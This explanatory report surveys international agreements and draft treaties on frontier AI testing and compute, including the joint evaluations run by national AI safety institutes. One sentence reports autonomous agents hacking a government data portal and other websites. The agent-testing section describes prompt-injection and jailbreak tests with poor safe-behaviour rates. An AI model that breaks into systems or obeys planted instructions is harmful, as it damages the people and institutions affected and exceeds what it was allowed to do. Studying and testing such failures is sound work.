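# International Agreements on Frontier AI Testing and Compute: Institutions, Power and Who Gains

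## The two problems in any agreement on AI testing and compute

International agreements on frontier AI are promises between governments, sometimes with companies as signatories, about how developers build, test and release the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Companies that train these models are called frontier developers. The agreements and proposals often cover safety testing and the computing power behind the models, known as compute.

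International agreements on AI are mostly loose so far. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The arrangement has no enforcement or verification, as the defence-policy site War on the Rocks noted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Stricter schemes, with treaty limits on compute and inspectors in data centres, are still proposals.

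### Testing

Safety testing means measuring a model's dangerous capabilities and behaviour before or after its release. Testers might check whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon or break into a power company's network, or whether it stays within the limits its operators set.

The case for international testing is that AI's dangers cross borders. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that people can use an AI product from abroad and that accidents and misuse in one country can affect others, so national rules may fail to protect even the country that writes them. Testing Australian models, for example, could not have stopped OpenAI's autonomous agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) from hacking into an Australian government data portal. OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its agents had hacked into the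 portal and other websites, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Governments can agree on which tests to run, who runs them, who sees the results and what happens when a model fails, or they can agree on much less. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would not require either country to test.

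### Compute

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, and specialised chips supply most of it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes it as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. Training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, is the most demanding stage. Answering one question takes far less compute, but so many people use these systems that running them consumed most AI compute by 2024.

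Training compute is usually measured by the total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations, in a training run. A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on that total.

Compute appeals to people drafting treaties because it is physical. A large data centre needs land, electricity and cooling equipment that a satellite can photograph, whereas an algorithm fits on a memory stick. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons for governing AI through compute: outsiders can detect it, suppliers can withhold it, anyone can count it, and very few firms make it. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. *An International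 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, says Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspectors would have fewer than twenty fabrication plants to watch.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. That is impressive for work based on public sources, but it leaves 4.5 million chips untraced, so someone could still hide a large number.

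Two things could undermine this. China is building its own chip supply chain, outside the bottlenecks just listed. The compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance is also falling, about tenfold every two years according to estimates cited by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years, and a compute cap that covers every dangerous model when governments agree to it would start to miss some well before then.

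### Who would have to agree

Frontier developers are mainly in the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) and China (DeepSeek). On some measures the two countries are close. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), cites Stanford University's AI Index as showing a US lead of 2.7 per cent in March 2026 on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between rival answers. The gap looks wider in hardware, which Arena does not directly measure. Bessent, who is not a neutral judge, said China's effort to build its own chips was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

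No agreement on frontier AI can do much without the United States and China. An agreement on compute also needs Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which train few of the leading models but make parts that nobody else can.

Any such agreement raises two problems. The parties have to agree to cooperate and then keep their word, and they have to decide how to divide the gains. Both problems arose in one week of November 2026, when the US and China found common ground on a danger to both while fighting over who gets AI chips. On the 16th the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. A few days later Bessent announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes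 that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement.

Political scientists distinguish two problems behind these questions. The enforcement problem is how to keep parties to a deal that each could gain by breaking. The bargaining problem is how to choose one deal among several that all parties prefer to no deal. This distinction follows Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, and two small games show the difference.

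### A game about cheating

Suppose two countries, A and B, each have a frontier developer about to release a model. Each government must either require its developer to complete a full round of safety tests or let it skip them and release sooner. The payoffs below are invented, and only their order matters. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
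| **A skips** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both test, both get reasonably safe models and neither falls behind, so each gets 3. If A skips testing while B tests, A's company takes the market and A still benefits from the safety of B's tested model, so A gets 5 and B gets 0. If both skip testing, they release at the same time, so neither gains a lead and everyone lives with two untested models. Each then gets 1.

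If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 5 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 0 by testing and 1 by skipping. A does better by skipping whatever B does, and B is in the same position. So both skip and get 1 each, when both could have got 3 by testing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to test doesn't solve it, because each country still does better by breaking the promise.

The chance of getting caught can change the result. In Fearon's version of the game, the gain from cheating depends on the lag between a violation and the other side's response. With no lag, a party would gain nothing by cheating, because the other side would stop cooperating at once. This is why so much of the writing on AI agreements is about verification, meaning checks on whether a party does what it promised. It is also a reason to expect agreements on testing to work differently from agreements on compute, since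 satellites can find a very large data centre but cannot show whether a company ran its tests for bioweapons risk last month or ran them properly.

The game also depends on the chosen payoffs, which are disputed in the case of AI. Suppose an untested model does most of its damage at home, so that being the only country to skip testing is worth 2 instead of 5. Then a country will test if it expects its rival to test, because 3 beats 2, and will skip only if it expects its rival to skip. The remaining obstacle is mistrust, which reassurance might be enough to remove. So a government's view of which game it is in depends on how dangerous it believes its own country's models to be. Fearon complains that most of the work in game-theoretic models generally goes into arguing about the parties' preferences, which the theory itself does not help determine.

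### A game about whose standard

In the second game, neither country wants to cheat. A and B both want a common testing standard, so that a model that passes in one country can be sold in the other and their scientists can compare results. But each already has its own standard. Its companies know how to meet it, its laboratories have the expertise, and the tests cover the dangers its government worries about most.

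| | B uses A's standard | B uses B's standard |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's standard** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses B's standard** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

Once both have settled on A's standard, B has no reason to leave, because leaving would cut its payoff from 2 to 1. The same is true for A under B's standard. Either arrangement would therefore hold without inspectors. A and B disagree about which standard to adopt, and better monitoring would not resolve that disagreement.

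Game theorists long called this the battle of the sexes, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. The name has gone out of fashion, as the political scientist Henry Farrell (2024) notes in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light*. He uses the game to explain Jack Knight's argument that power shapes social rules more than most economists think.

Power affects the outcome most clearly through the outside option, which is what a party gets if there is no agreement. In the table, both countries get 1 without a common standard. Suppose A's home market is so large that its companies hardly need foreign approval, and its no-agreement payoff rises to 2.5. A will now refuse B's standard, which would give it only 2, while B still prefers A's standard to no agreement. A's standard is then the only possible deal, even though A has not threatened anybody. Fearon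 expresses the same idea by saying that the state that loses less from a failure to cooperate is the more powerful one on that issue.

Fearon warns that two-by-two games are only minimal models of bargaining, since real negotiators make offers over months or years, hold out, and bluff about the least they would accept. They also have far more than two options. A compute cap can be set at any number of FLOP, and each level favors some party. A treaty with a cap low enough to bind only the country with the most chips is very different from one with a cap that no developer will reach for three years.

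### The frontier, and a division of labour to test

A single chart can show both games. Each point is a possible deal, with A's gain on the horizontal axis and B's gain on the vertical axis. The outcome without an agreement is near the lower left corner. Moving up and to the right benefits both countries, and they can keep doing so until they reach an outer edge that slopes down from left to right. That edge is the Pareto frontier, the set of deals in which no party can gain more unless another gets less.

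In the testing game, the countries are stuck inside the frontier at 1 each, and the difficulty is getting to 3 each. The outcomes where only one country skips testing are also on the frontier, but no country would sign a treaty that gives it 0 when it gets 1 without a treaty. In the standards game, (4, 2) and (2, 4) are both on the frontier, and the difficulty is choosing between them.

An institution is a lasting set of rules that shapes what its members do, whether or not an organisation runs it. For example, a common list of tests that governments follow year after year is an institution even if it has no office or staff. Koopmanschap and Barten use the word more narrowly, for the body that enforces an agreement's rules, settles disputes and penalises violations.

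In a simple account, institutions supply the monitoring that makes cheating unattractive, which lets the parties reach the Pareto frontier, where no party can gain without another losing. Power then determines which point on the frontier they settle on. Scholars in the 1980s mostly studied the role of institutions, until Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that the real fights in global communications were over which point to choose.

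This is a hypothesis, and there are good reasons to doubt that the two halves are so separate. Fearon holds that nearly every attempt at cooperation involves bargaining and then enforcement, and that each problem affects the other. Combining the two games shows how. Suppose A and B both test, but on A's terms, so that they get 4 and 2 where an even deal would give 3 each, and suppose that skipping alone still yields 5. A now gains only 1 by cheating, while B gains 3. The deal is harder to keep than an even one because A's power produced an unequal split. Fearon's model has the same result, with the qualification that a weak state will accept worse terms because having no deal would hurt it more.

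Enforcement problems can also affect bargaining. Governments that expect any deal to collapse have no reason to bargain seriously over its terms, so negotiations can fail before anyone discusses inspections. When talks between rivals are vague, outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether the two sides disagree about the terms or neither believes any terms would hold.

Institutions may also help choose among possible agreements. Martin and Simmons (1998), in *Theories and Empirical Studies of International Institutions*, cite research arguing that the European Court of Justice picked one of several possible ways to complete the European Community's internal market, and that member states accepted it because any of them was better than failure. Critics have disputed that reading, but if it is right, a court settled a question that powerful states would decide in the simpler account. An AI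 testing body could play a similar role if its methods spread because they were the obvious ones to use, even where a strong country would have preferred its own.

Four views of AI agreements give these problems different weight. The first holds that institutions make cooperation possible by giving rivals the information and rules they need to trust a deal. The second holds that power decides how the gains are divided, whatever the institutions look like. The third emphasizes relative gains, meaning what a party gains compared with its rival. On this view, the fear of falling behind will keep cooperation shallow even where both sides would benefit. The fourth treats AI companies as parties in their own right, with interests that no government fully controls; private industry held most AI compute when Sastry and colleagues surveyed it in 2024.

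## Government agreements on testing frontier models

Most government agreements on frontier testing go back to a two-day summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. China joined the general declaration on the opening day but stayed out of the testing plan that a smaller group announced the next day.

### Bletchley: a declaration and a testing plan

The UK government (2023) reported that the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, supported the Bletchley Declaration. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the signatories affirm that companies building unusually powerful AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through testing. They encourage those companies to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. No government committed to testing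 models or letting anyone else test them.

The testing plan in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States), the EU, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. China did not sign, as Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* noted. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Rishi Sunak described the participants as "like-minded governments and AI companies".

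Under the plan, each government helps ensure that outsiders test the frontier models developed in its country, before and after release. Governments would then share the results with other countries where the model will be used, "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately". Most of the companies on the list are American, so in practice the other signatories relied on the US government to arrange the tests and share the results.

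The plan has no inspector and no penalties for noncompliance. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest" in testing, and "will plan to collaborate". These promises are hard to breach because they commit governments only to planning. The companies' commitments are just as loose. Their later safety pledges in Seoul and their access deals with individual governments are separate arrangements. Still, the plan states that companies should not be the only ones evaluating their own models, and Britain launched an AI Safety Institute at the summit to do some of this evaluation.

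### The network of institutes

An AI safety or security institute is a government body that tests frontier AI models. In November 2024, ten of these bodies and similar offices formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco (Jackson, 2024, *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*). The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy, which had joined the Bletchley plan, are not separate members, and China is not a member.

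In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' founding *Mission Statement*, members say they "intend to prioritize" work in four areas and plan to share research results "as appropriate". Nobody checks whether they do, and a member that does nothing loses only its influence over the network's methods.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain's institute became its coordinator. MLex highlighted the dropped word in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The change seems smaller given that the network's joint tests had focused on methodology from the start.

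The network still had the same ten members in 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), but their involvement varies. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, traced each institute's role in the three joint tests the network had published by October 2026. The United States helped lead the pilot in 2024, commented on part of the second test, and took no part in the third. It remains a member, and its standards agency, NIST, announced the network's agreed evaluation practices in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

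### The pilot: one model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download. They used school maths problems and a reading test that includes questions the text doesn't answer. The American institute also ran a test in fourteen languages, and the model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili.

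*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the three institutes got different scores and explains why.

| Institute | Maths, first result (%) | Maths, after debugging (%) | Reading score | Instructions on the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
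| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

The gap in maths scores came from the institutes' software, which extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on how long the model could reason. After the teams shared code and read the transcripts together, Singapore's score rose by more than six points and the gap nearly closed.

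The reading gap was harder to remove because nobody had made a mistake. The American team had spent extra time finding the instructions that got the best performance from the model, while the British team had simply asked the questions. The scores differed by more than nine points, and both margins of error were under half a point, so chance does not explain the gap. Which score is right depends on the purpose of the test. Someone worried about a skilled attacker wants to know the most a model can do, while someone buying a model for an office may care more about how it handles an ordinary request.

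If an agreement had required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 on the reading test, Llama would have needed them based on the American result but not the British or Singaporean ones.

### Ten languages, and one dead poet

In its next joint test, published in February 2025, the network examined whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore and Japan led the multilingual part, and all ten members had some role in the wider exercise. The institutes tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, with prompts in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The institutes produced over 6,000 new translations. A third model judged the answers, and human reviewers checked its judgments.

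*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English. On average, reviewers accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were weakest against attempts to trick the models.

The automated judge was a bigger worry, because it disagreed with the human reviewers in 18.9 per cent of Japanese cases and 15 per cent of Telugu ones. When they disagreed, the model had often opened with a warning and then given the harmful information anyway. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model gave practical advice and suggested talking to a lawyer. The automated judge accepted this answer, but the human reviewer did not.

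Careful reviewers can judge the same answer differently because their countries' laws differ. The Canadian institute, which checked the Cantonese answers, encountered a copyright prompt about T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Eliot died in 1965, and his copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016 but lasts in Britain until the end of 2035. Reproducing the whole poem may therefore be illegal in one member country but lawful and helpful in another.

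A separate cybersecurity strand, led by Britain, tested one model on 40 hacking tasks and a set of 13,000 prompts that France supplied, with ten attempts at each. This time the members agreed on their instructions beforehand and all used Britain's testing software, Inspect. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) reported that this made the review faster than in the pilot. It also asked for better scoring rules, because reviewers working in a single language could still disagree about the same answer.

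### Testing agents

In July 2025 nine institutes, all the members except the United States, turned to testing agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in nine languages for fraud and for leaks of sensitive information. For example, an agent should refuse when a user tells it to fetch someone else's chat history, and it should ignore an instruction planted in a file to send the user's money to a stranger.

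The agents did badly, with one model behaving safely in about 46 per cent of cases on average and the other in about 23 per cent. These figures are not comparable with the multilingual results because the models and tasks were different, and each language had only 156 tasks. But they suggest that a model's safe behaviour in conversation is a poor guide to what it will do with tools.

Scoring also became harder. Two automated judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the judge and the language. When an agent started on a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, the reviewers tended to count it as a failure, while some of the judges did not. The reviewers also disagreed with each other, for example over whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

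A good safety score could also mislead. The models resisted planted instructions better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian reviewers suspected that this was because the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi. If so, the models will become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. A treaty that relied on a single safety score would give a model a better rating for being less capable.

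For the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two openly released models on two sets of hacking tasks, changing one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, made one model perform worse and hardly affected the other, though Seah and colleagues contradict themselves about which model got worse. Doubling the amount of text a model could process on each task led to almost no additional successes.

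Faults in the test mattered more. A keyword search found signs of problems with the testing environment in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts on the easier set of tasks, and in 13 per cent of the other's. In one task, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which ruined four out of ten attempts. An institute that corrected the name would have rated the same model as better at hacking.

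### Why a common method is a coordination problem

As long as institutes only want to compare results, they are in the standards game described in the previous section, and none of them gains by secretly using a different method. This fits the switch to Inspect, which members used because it saved them work.

Governments that test models together still have to choose whose method to use. Singapore ran the multilingual, fraud and leakage tests on its own platform, Moonshot, while the strands that Britain led used Inspect. Adan and colleagues found that in all three exercises the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent test, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring guides. There is no record of Canada running a model in any exercise either, so national income does not fully explain which countries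 ran the models. The documents do not show whether Kenya or Canada wanted a larger part.

Membership in the network and influence over the scoring tools matter for accuracy as well as status. In the agent test, the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India has no institute in the network, and Kenya, which could check the Kiswahili, had little say over the scoring tools.

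Without agreement on testing methods, governments could also cheat. So far nothing has depended on the network's scores, and its members warned against reading the multilingual and cybersecurity results as a verdict on whether a model was fit for release. If a high score for dangerous capability could delay a release, a government with a national champion to protect would have a reason to prefer the method that finds less. It could do this without faking anything, since using plain instructions instead of careful ones changed the score by nine points in the pilot, and both approaches are respectable.

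The members have started to reduce that leeway. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed that evaluators should state their purpose in advance, explain their choices and make their tests repeatable. In Seoul in 2026, they completed a first guidance document for outside evaluators, which covers model settings, scoring and how much effort to put into getting a model's best performance. They plan to work on agents next.

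Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible but withholding details that could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. That seems right, but it means other governments will find it hardest to repeat tests for the risks that worry them most.

### Laws, treaties and reports

The EU AI Act is the only instrument here that penalizes failure to test. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, so American developers have to comply even though the US government never agreed to it. The duties for new models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

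The Act's testing duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must evaluate such a model with up-to-date methods, run adversarial tests, document the results, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The developer may do the testing itself, but the Commission's AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluation, if necessary with access to the source code. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

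These powers are substantial but have two weaknesses. Like the compute cap in the previous section, the FLOP threshold will miss more of the dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a smaller model individually, but it first has to notice that a dangerous model has been missed. A company can also avoid the law by keeping a model out of Europe. This is less attractive to companies with a larger EU market, so the law's reach depends partly on Europe's buying power.

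The Act also depends on the kind of methods the network is trying to produce, because its duty to use up-to-date evaluation has little effect if evaluators cannot agree on which methods are up to date. The AI Office, which enforces the Act, also took part in the agent test.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day. The convention binds only those that ratify it, and it takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council members. Under it, governments must require testing before first use "where appropriate". They have more freedom in how they apply the convention to private companies than to public bodies, which is a large gap because private companies build the frontier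 models. National security activities are exempt. Parties must set up oversight at home and report to one another, but the convention provides for no fines or inspectors.

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies in which the EU also takes part, relies on public disclosure. Its 2023 code of conduct asks developers to test their models internally and to let outsiders test them. Since 2025, companies have been able to report their practices in a common questionnaire, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes their answers. Taking part is voluntary, and nobody audits the answers. They are useful for comparing what companies claim about their testing, but they don't show whether the claims are true.

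The United Nations has the widest membership but the smallest role in testing. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue on AI governance, with meetings set for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel assesses research and does not examine models for governments. Sunak had announced a similar expert group at Bletchley, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and inspired by the UN's climate panel. Such a body can help governments agree on the dangers, but it cannot check whether a particular developer ran its tests.

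China belongs to the UN, signed the Bletchley Declaration and has agreed to separate talks with the United States, but it is not part of the testing plan, the network or the G7. The EU AI Act applies to Chinese companies if they offer their models in Europe.

### Breadth and obligation compared

Agreements with many members rarely impose firm duties. The table lists the agreements roughly from widest to narrowest membership, counting the EU as one party.

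| Agreement | Who is in | What is owed on testing | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and dialogue | All UN members | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing |
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Encouragement to developers | Nobody | Nothing |
| Council of Europe convention | Countries that ratify it; the US, UK and EU have signed | Governments require tests "where appropriate" | National oversight bodies; parties report to one another | No penalty in the treaty |
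| Bletchley testing plan | 10 countries, the EU and 10 companies | Plans to test models and share results | Nobody | Nothing |
| Network of institutes | 9 countries and the EU | Voluntary work on shared methods | Members compare results | Nothing |
| G7 reporting framework | G7 governments, and companies that choose to report | Voluntary answers about testing | Readers of the published answers | Possible embarrassment |
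| EU AI Act | The EU's 27 countries; applies to any company offering models there | Evaluation and adversarial testing of models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office | Fines up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal from the market |

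## Proposed treaties and organisations for AI compute

None of the agreements described so far limits how much compute a developer may use. Researchers have drafted treaties that would set such limits, and have designed organisations that would control access to chips or train the largest models themselves. No government has adopted any of these plans, but they are worth studying because drafting a full agreement means deciding questions that diplomats have so far avoided, such as who may inspect a data centre and who can block the inspection.

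### A ban above a fixed size

The bluntest proposal is to forbid training above a set amount of compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a complete draft treaty that sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, for armies as well as companies. For training runs between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, governments would make developers show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and protection against theft. The treaty would also ban human-level AI, however little compute it needs.

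Miotti's treaty would ban owning and using models above its compute limit, as well as building them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twenty times that limit. Read literally, the treaty would have required governments to shut down GPT-4, which was already on the market when Miotti published the proposal.

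The text provides little enforcement and no penalties of its own. Governments would report their own large stocks of chips, and this reporting must make it possible to detect secret sites. But the text leaves both the rules for outside inspections and the agency that would check compliance to later talks. A government that suspects someone of building highly dangerous AI would report the suspicion to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a response.

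Any country may join, and the treaty takes effect sixty days after two countries have ratified it. Two countries with no frontier developers could therefore bring it into force. Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, but the treaty has no voting rule for changing it. Members would also promise to work in good faith towards spreading the benefits of safe AI around the world, but the treaty doesn't specify what each country would receive.

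### An agreement run by Washington and Beijing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* supplies much of the detail that Miotti left out. Its drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects AI far more capable than people to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. The agreement would also ban training above 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing models, including those above the limit, but could give each one no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

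Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and either side could refuse.

The draft also limits chips. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days. This threshold follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, on optimistic assumptions, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, the largest legal unmonitored cluster could reach 10^22 operations, the level where monitoring of training begins, in a little over a week. It would take about two years to reach the banned level of 10^24.

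The drafters think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect real difficulty finding those with fewer than 100.

As training becomes more efficient, a fixed compute limit allows more capable models, so the agreement also restricts research into more efficient training and permits monitored runs to use only techniques on an approved list. These restrictions are the agreement's most intrusive part and probably the hardest to enforce, since the drafters accept that a project on a new kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

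An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Its decisions would need the consent of both, and either could veto a decision by the technical staff. In urgent cases, the head of the staff could change the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The council could also amend the agreement for every member. Other countries could suggest amendments but not vote on them.

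These vetoes would let China or the United States block a challenge inspection, meaning a short-notice visit to a suspected site, on its own territory. Such inspections need consensus on the council, and the text does not exclude the suspected country from the decision. Either country could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement.

The remaining options are each side's own intelligence work, the inspectors already inside declared facilities, and force. A member with credible evidence that someone is racing towards superintelligence may act without waiting for the council. It should normally begin with measures such as sanctions and visa bans, but it may go on to sabotage computers, seize chips and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. The other members promise not to retaliate if the action was necessary and proportionate.

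This threat might work against a small country, but carrying it out against the United States or China would risk a war between nuclear powers, so neither has much reason to believe it. The likelier deterrent between these two countries, which matter most, is that each would resume training if it caught the other cheating. The gain from cheating would then depend, as Fearon argued, on how long the other side takes to respond.

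A country that joins could keep its AI chips and buy more. The agreement presumes approval for chip sales between members and refusal for sales to non-members, though non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries. Each sale of chipmaking machines would need the council's consensus, so the United States could continue to keep the best ones from China, and either country could keep a third out of the industry. The proposal lists the loss of the American lead in AI among its drawbacks, but the consensus rule would protect some of the American lead in hardware.

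### Permission to train

Other plans would let developers train very large models if they meet certain conditions. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and wrote their own, which they call a conditional treaty. Government institutes would test models above a compute threshold at intervals during development, with access to their inner workings. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the government would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and risk management.

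Scholefield and colleagues leave the institutes to set the threshold. This is defensible, since the existing proposals they reviewed would trigger regulation at anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Leaving the threshold open also postpones the bargaining over which countries' companies the treaty affects.

The treaty relies on the kind of testing that the network of institutes is still trying to standardise. According to the review, Britain's institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also report that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so other governments would have to accept its results. This creates a conflict of interest, because the American institute would decide whether to pause OpenAI and a Chinese body would decide whether to pause DeepSeek.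 Inspectors, customs records and reports from cloud companies could reveal a large training run, but they would not show whether an institute had been too lenient.

The proposed treaty would include the United States and China from the start. It would cover military models and allow no exemption for an international laboratory. The proposal specifies neither a voting rule nor a penalty for a government that fails to order a pause. According to the proposal, an agreement may need to offer incentives, and the most promising are trade and benefit sharing (giving other countries access to models, compute or the income from them), but the treaty's provisions include neither.

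Robert Trager and colleagues made trade the centre of their plan in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, an International AI Organisation would certify countries whose AI rules meet international standards. Firms would need a licence to train above a compute threshold, which Trager's group suggested setting at 10^24 FLOP, and cloud companies could turn away firms without one. To keep its certificate, a country would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

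Under the trade rule, certified countries punish uncertified ones themselves, so the organisation needs no powers of its own to do so. In the standards game, this worsens the outside option, because a country that stays out loses customers. That loss would be small if the members were ten small economies, but very large if they included the United States and China. The plan would therefore do most to attract other countries after those two, the hardest to recruit, had joined.

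### An IAEA and an NPT for AI

Belfield took his models from nuclear diplomacy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons, and it also promotes peaceful nuclear technology. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) commits members without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, and most rely on IAEA inspections to show that they comply.

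Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would write safety standards and check that companies and data centres meet them. It would also help countries benefit from AI, for example by building up their skills and computing infrastructure. Trager's organisation would certify whole countries, while Belfield's would check particular firms and facilities, though he regards this as a difference of degree.

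Scrutiny would begin at 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the level at which Miotti would ban training. This threshold would rise over time so that it applied to only a few models. Developers of models above it would assess the risks before training and submit to independent tests. They might later need a regulator's approval to start training.

Belfield expects the agency to grow slowly out of the network of institutes and the AI summits. Governments would begin by comparing test results and agreeing on standards. They would then check whether companies had published what they promised, and only then try out data centre inspections. He points out that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

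The penalty comes from a second institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulation. This threat is strong against a country that needs foreign chips and has no influence over their suppliers, but weak against the United States, where Nvidia designs most of these chips. It will weaken against China as Chinese factories improve.

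The comparison with nuclear materials is better than it first appears. Critics object that AI is intangible software, but Belfield replies that only the finished model is intangible, not the process that makes it. He adds that each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its diplomatic status makes it hard to include in a treaty. Nuclear practice also offers a way around this problem. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. The draft superintelligence agreement suggests doing the same for AI.

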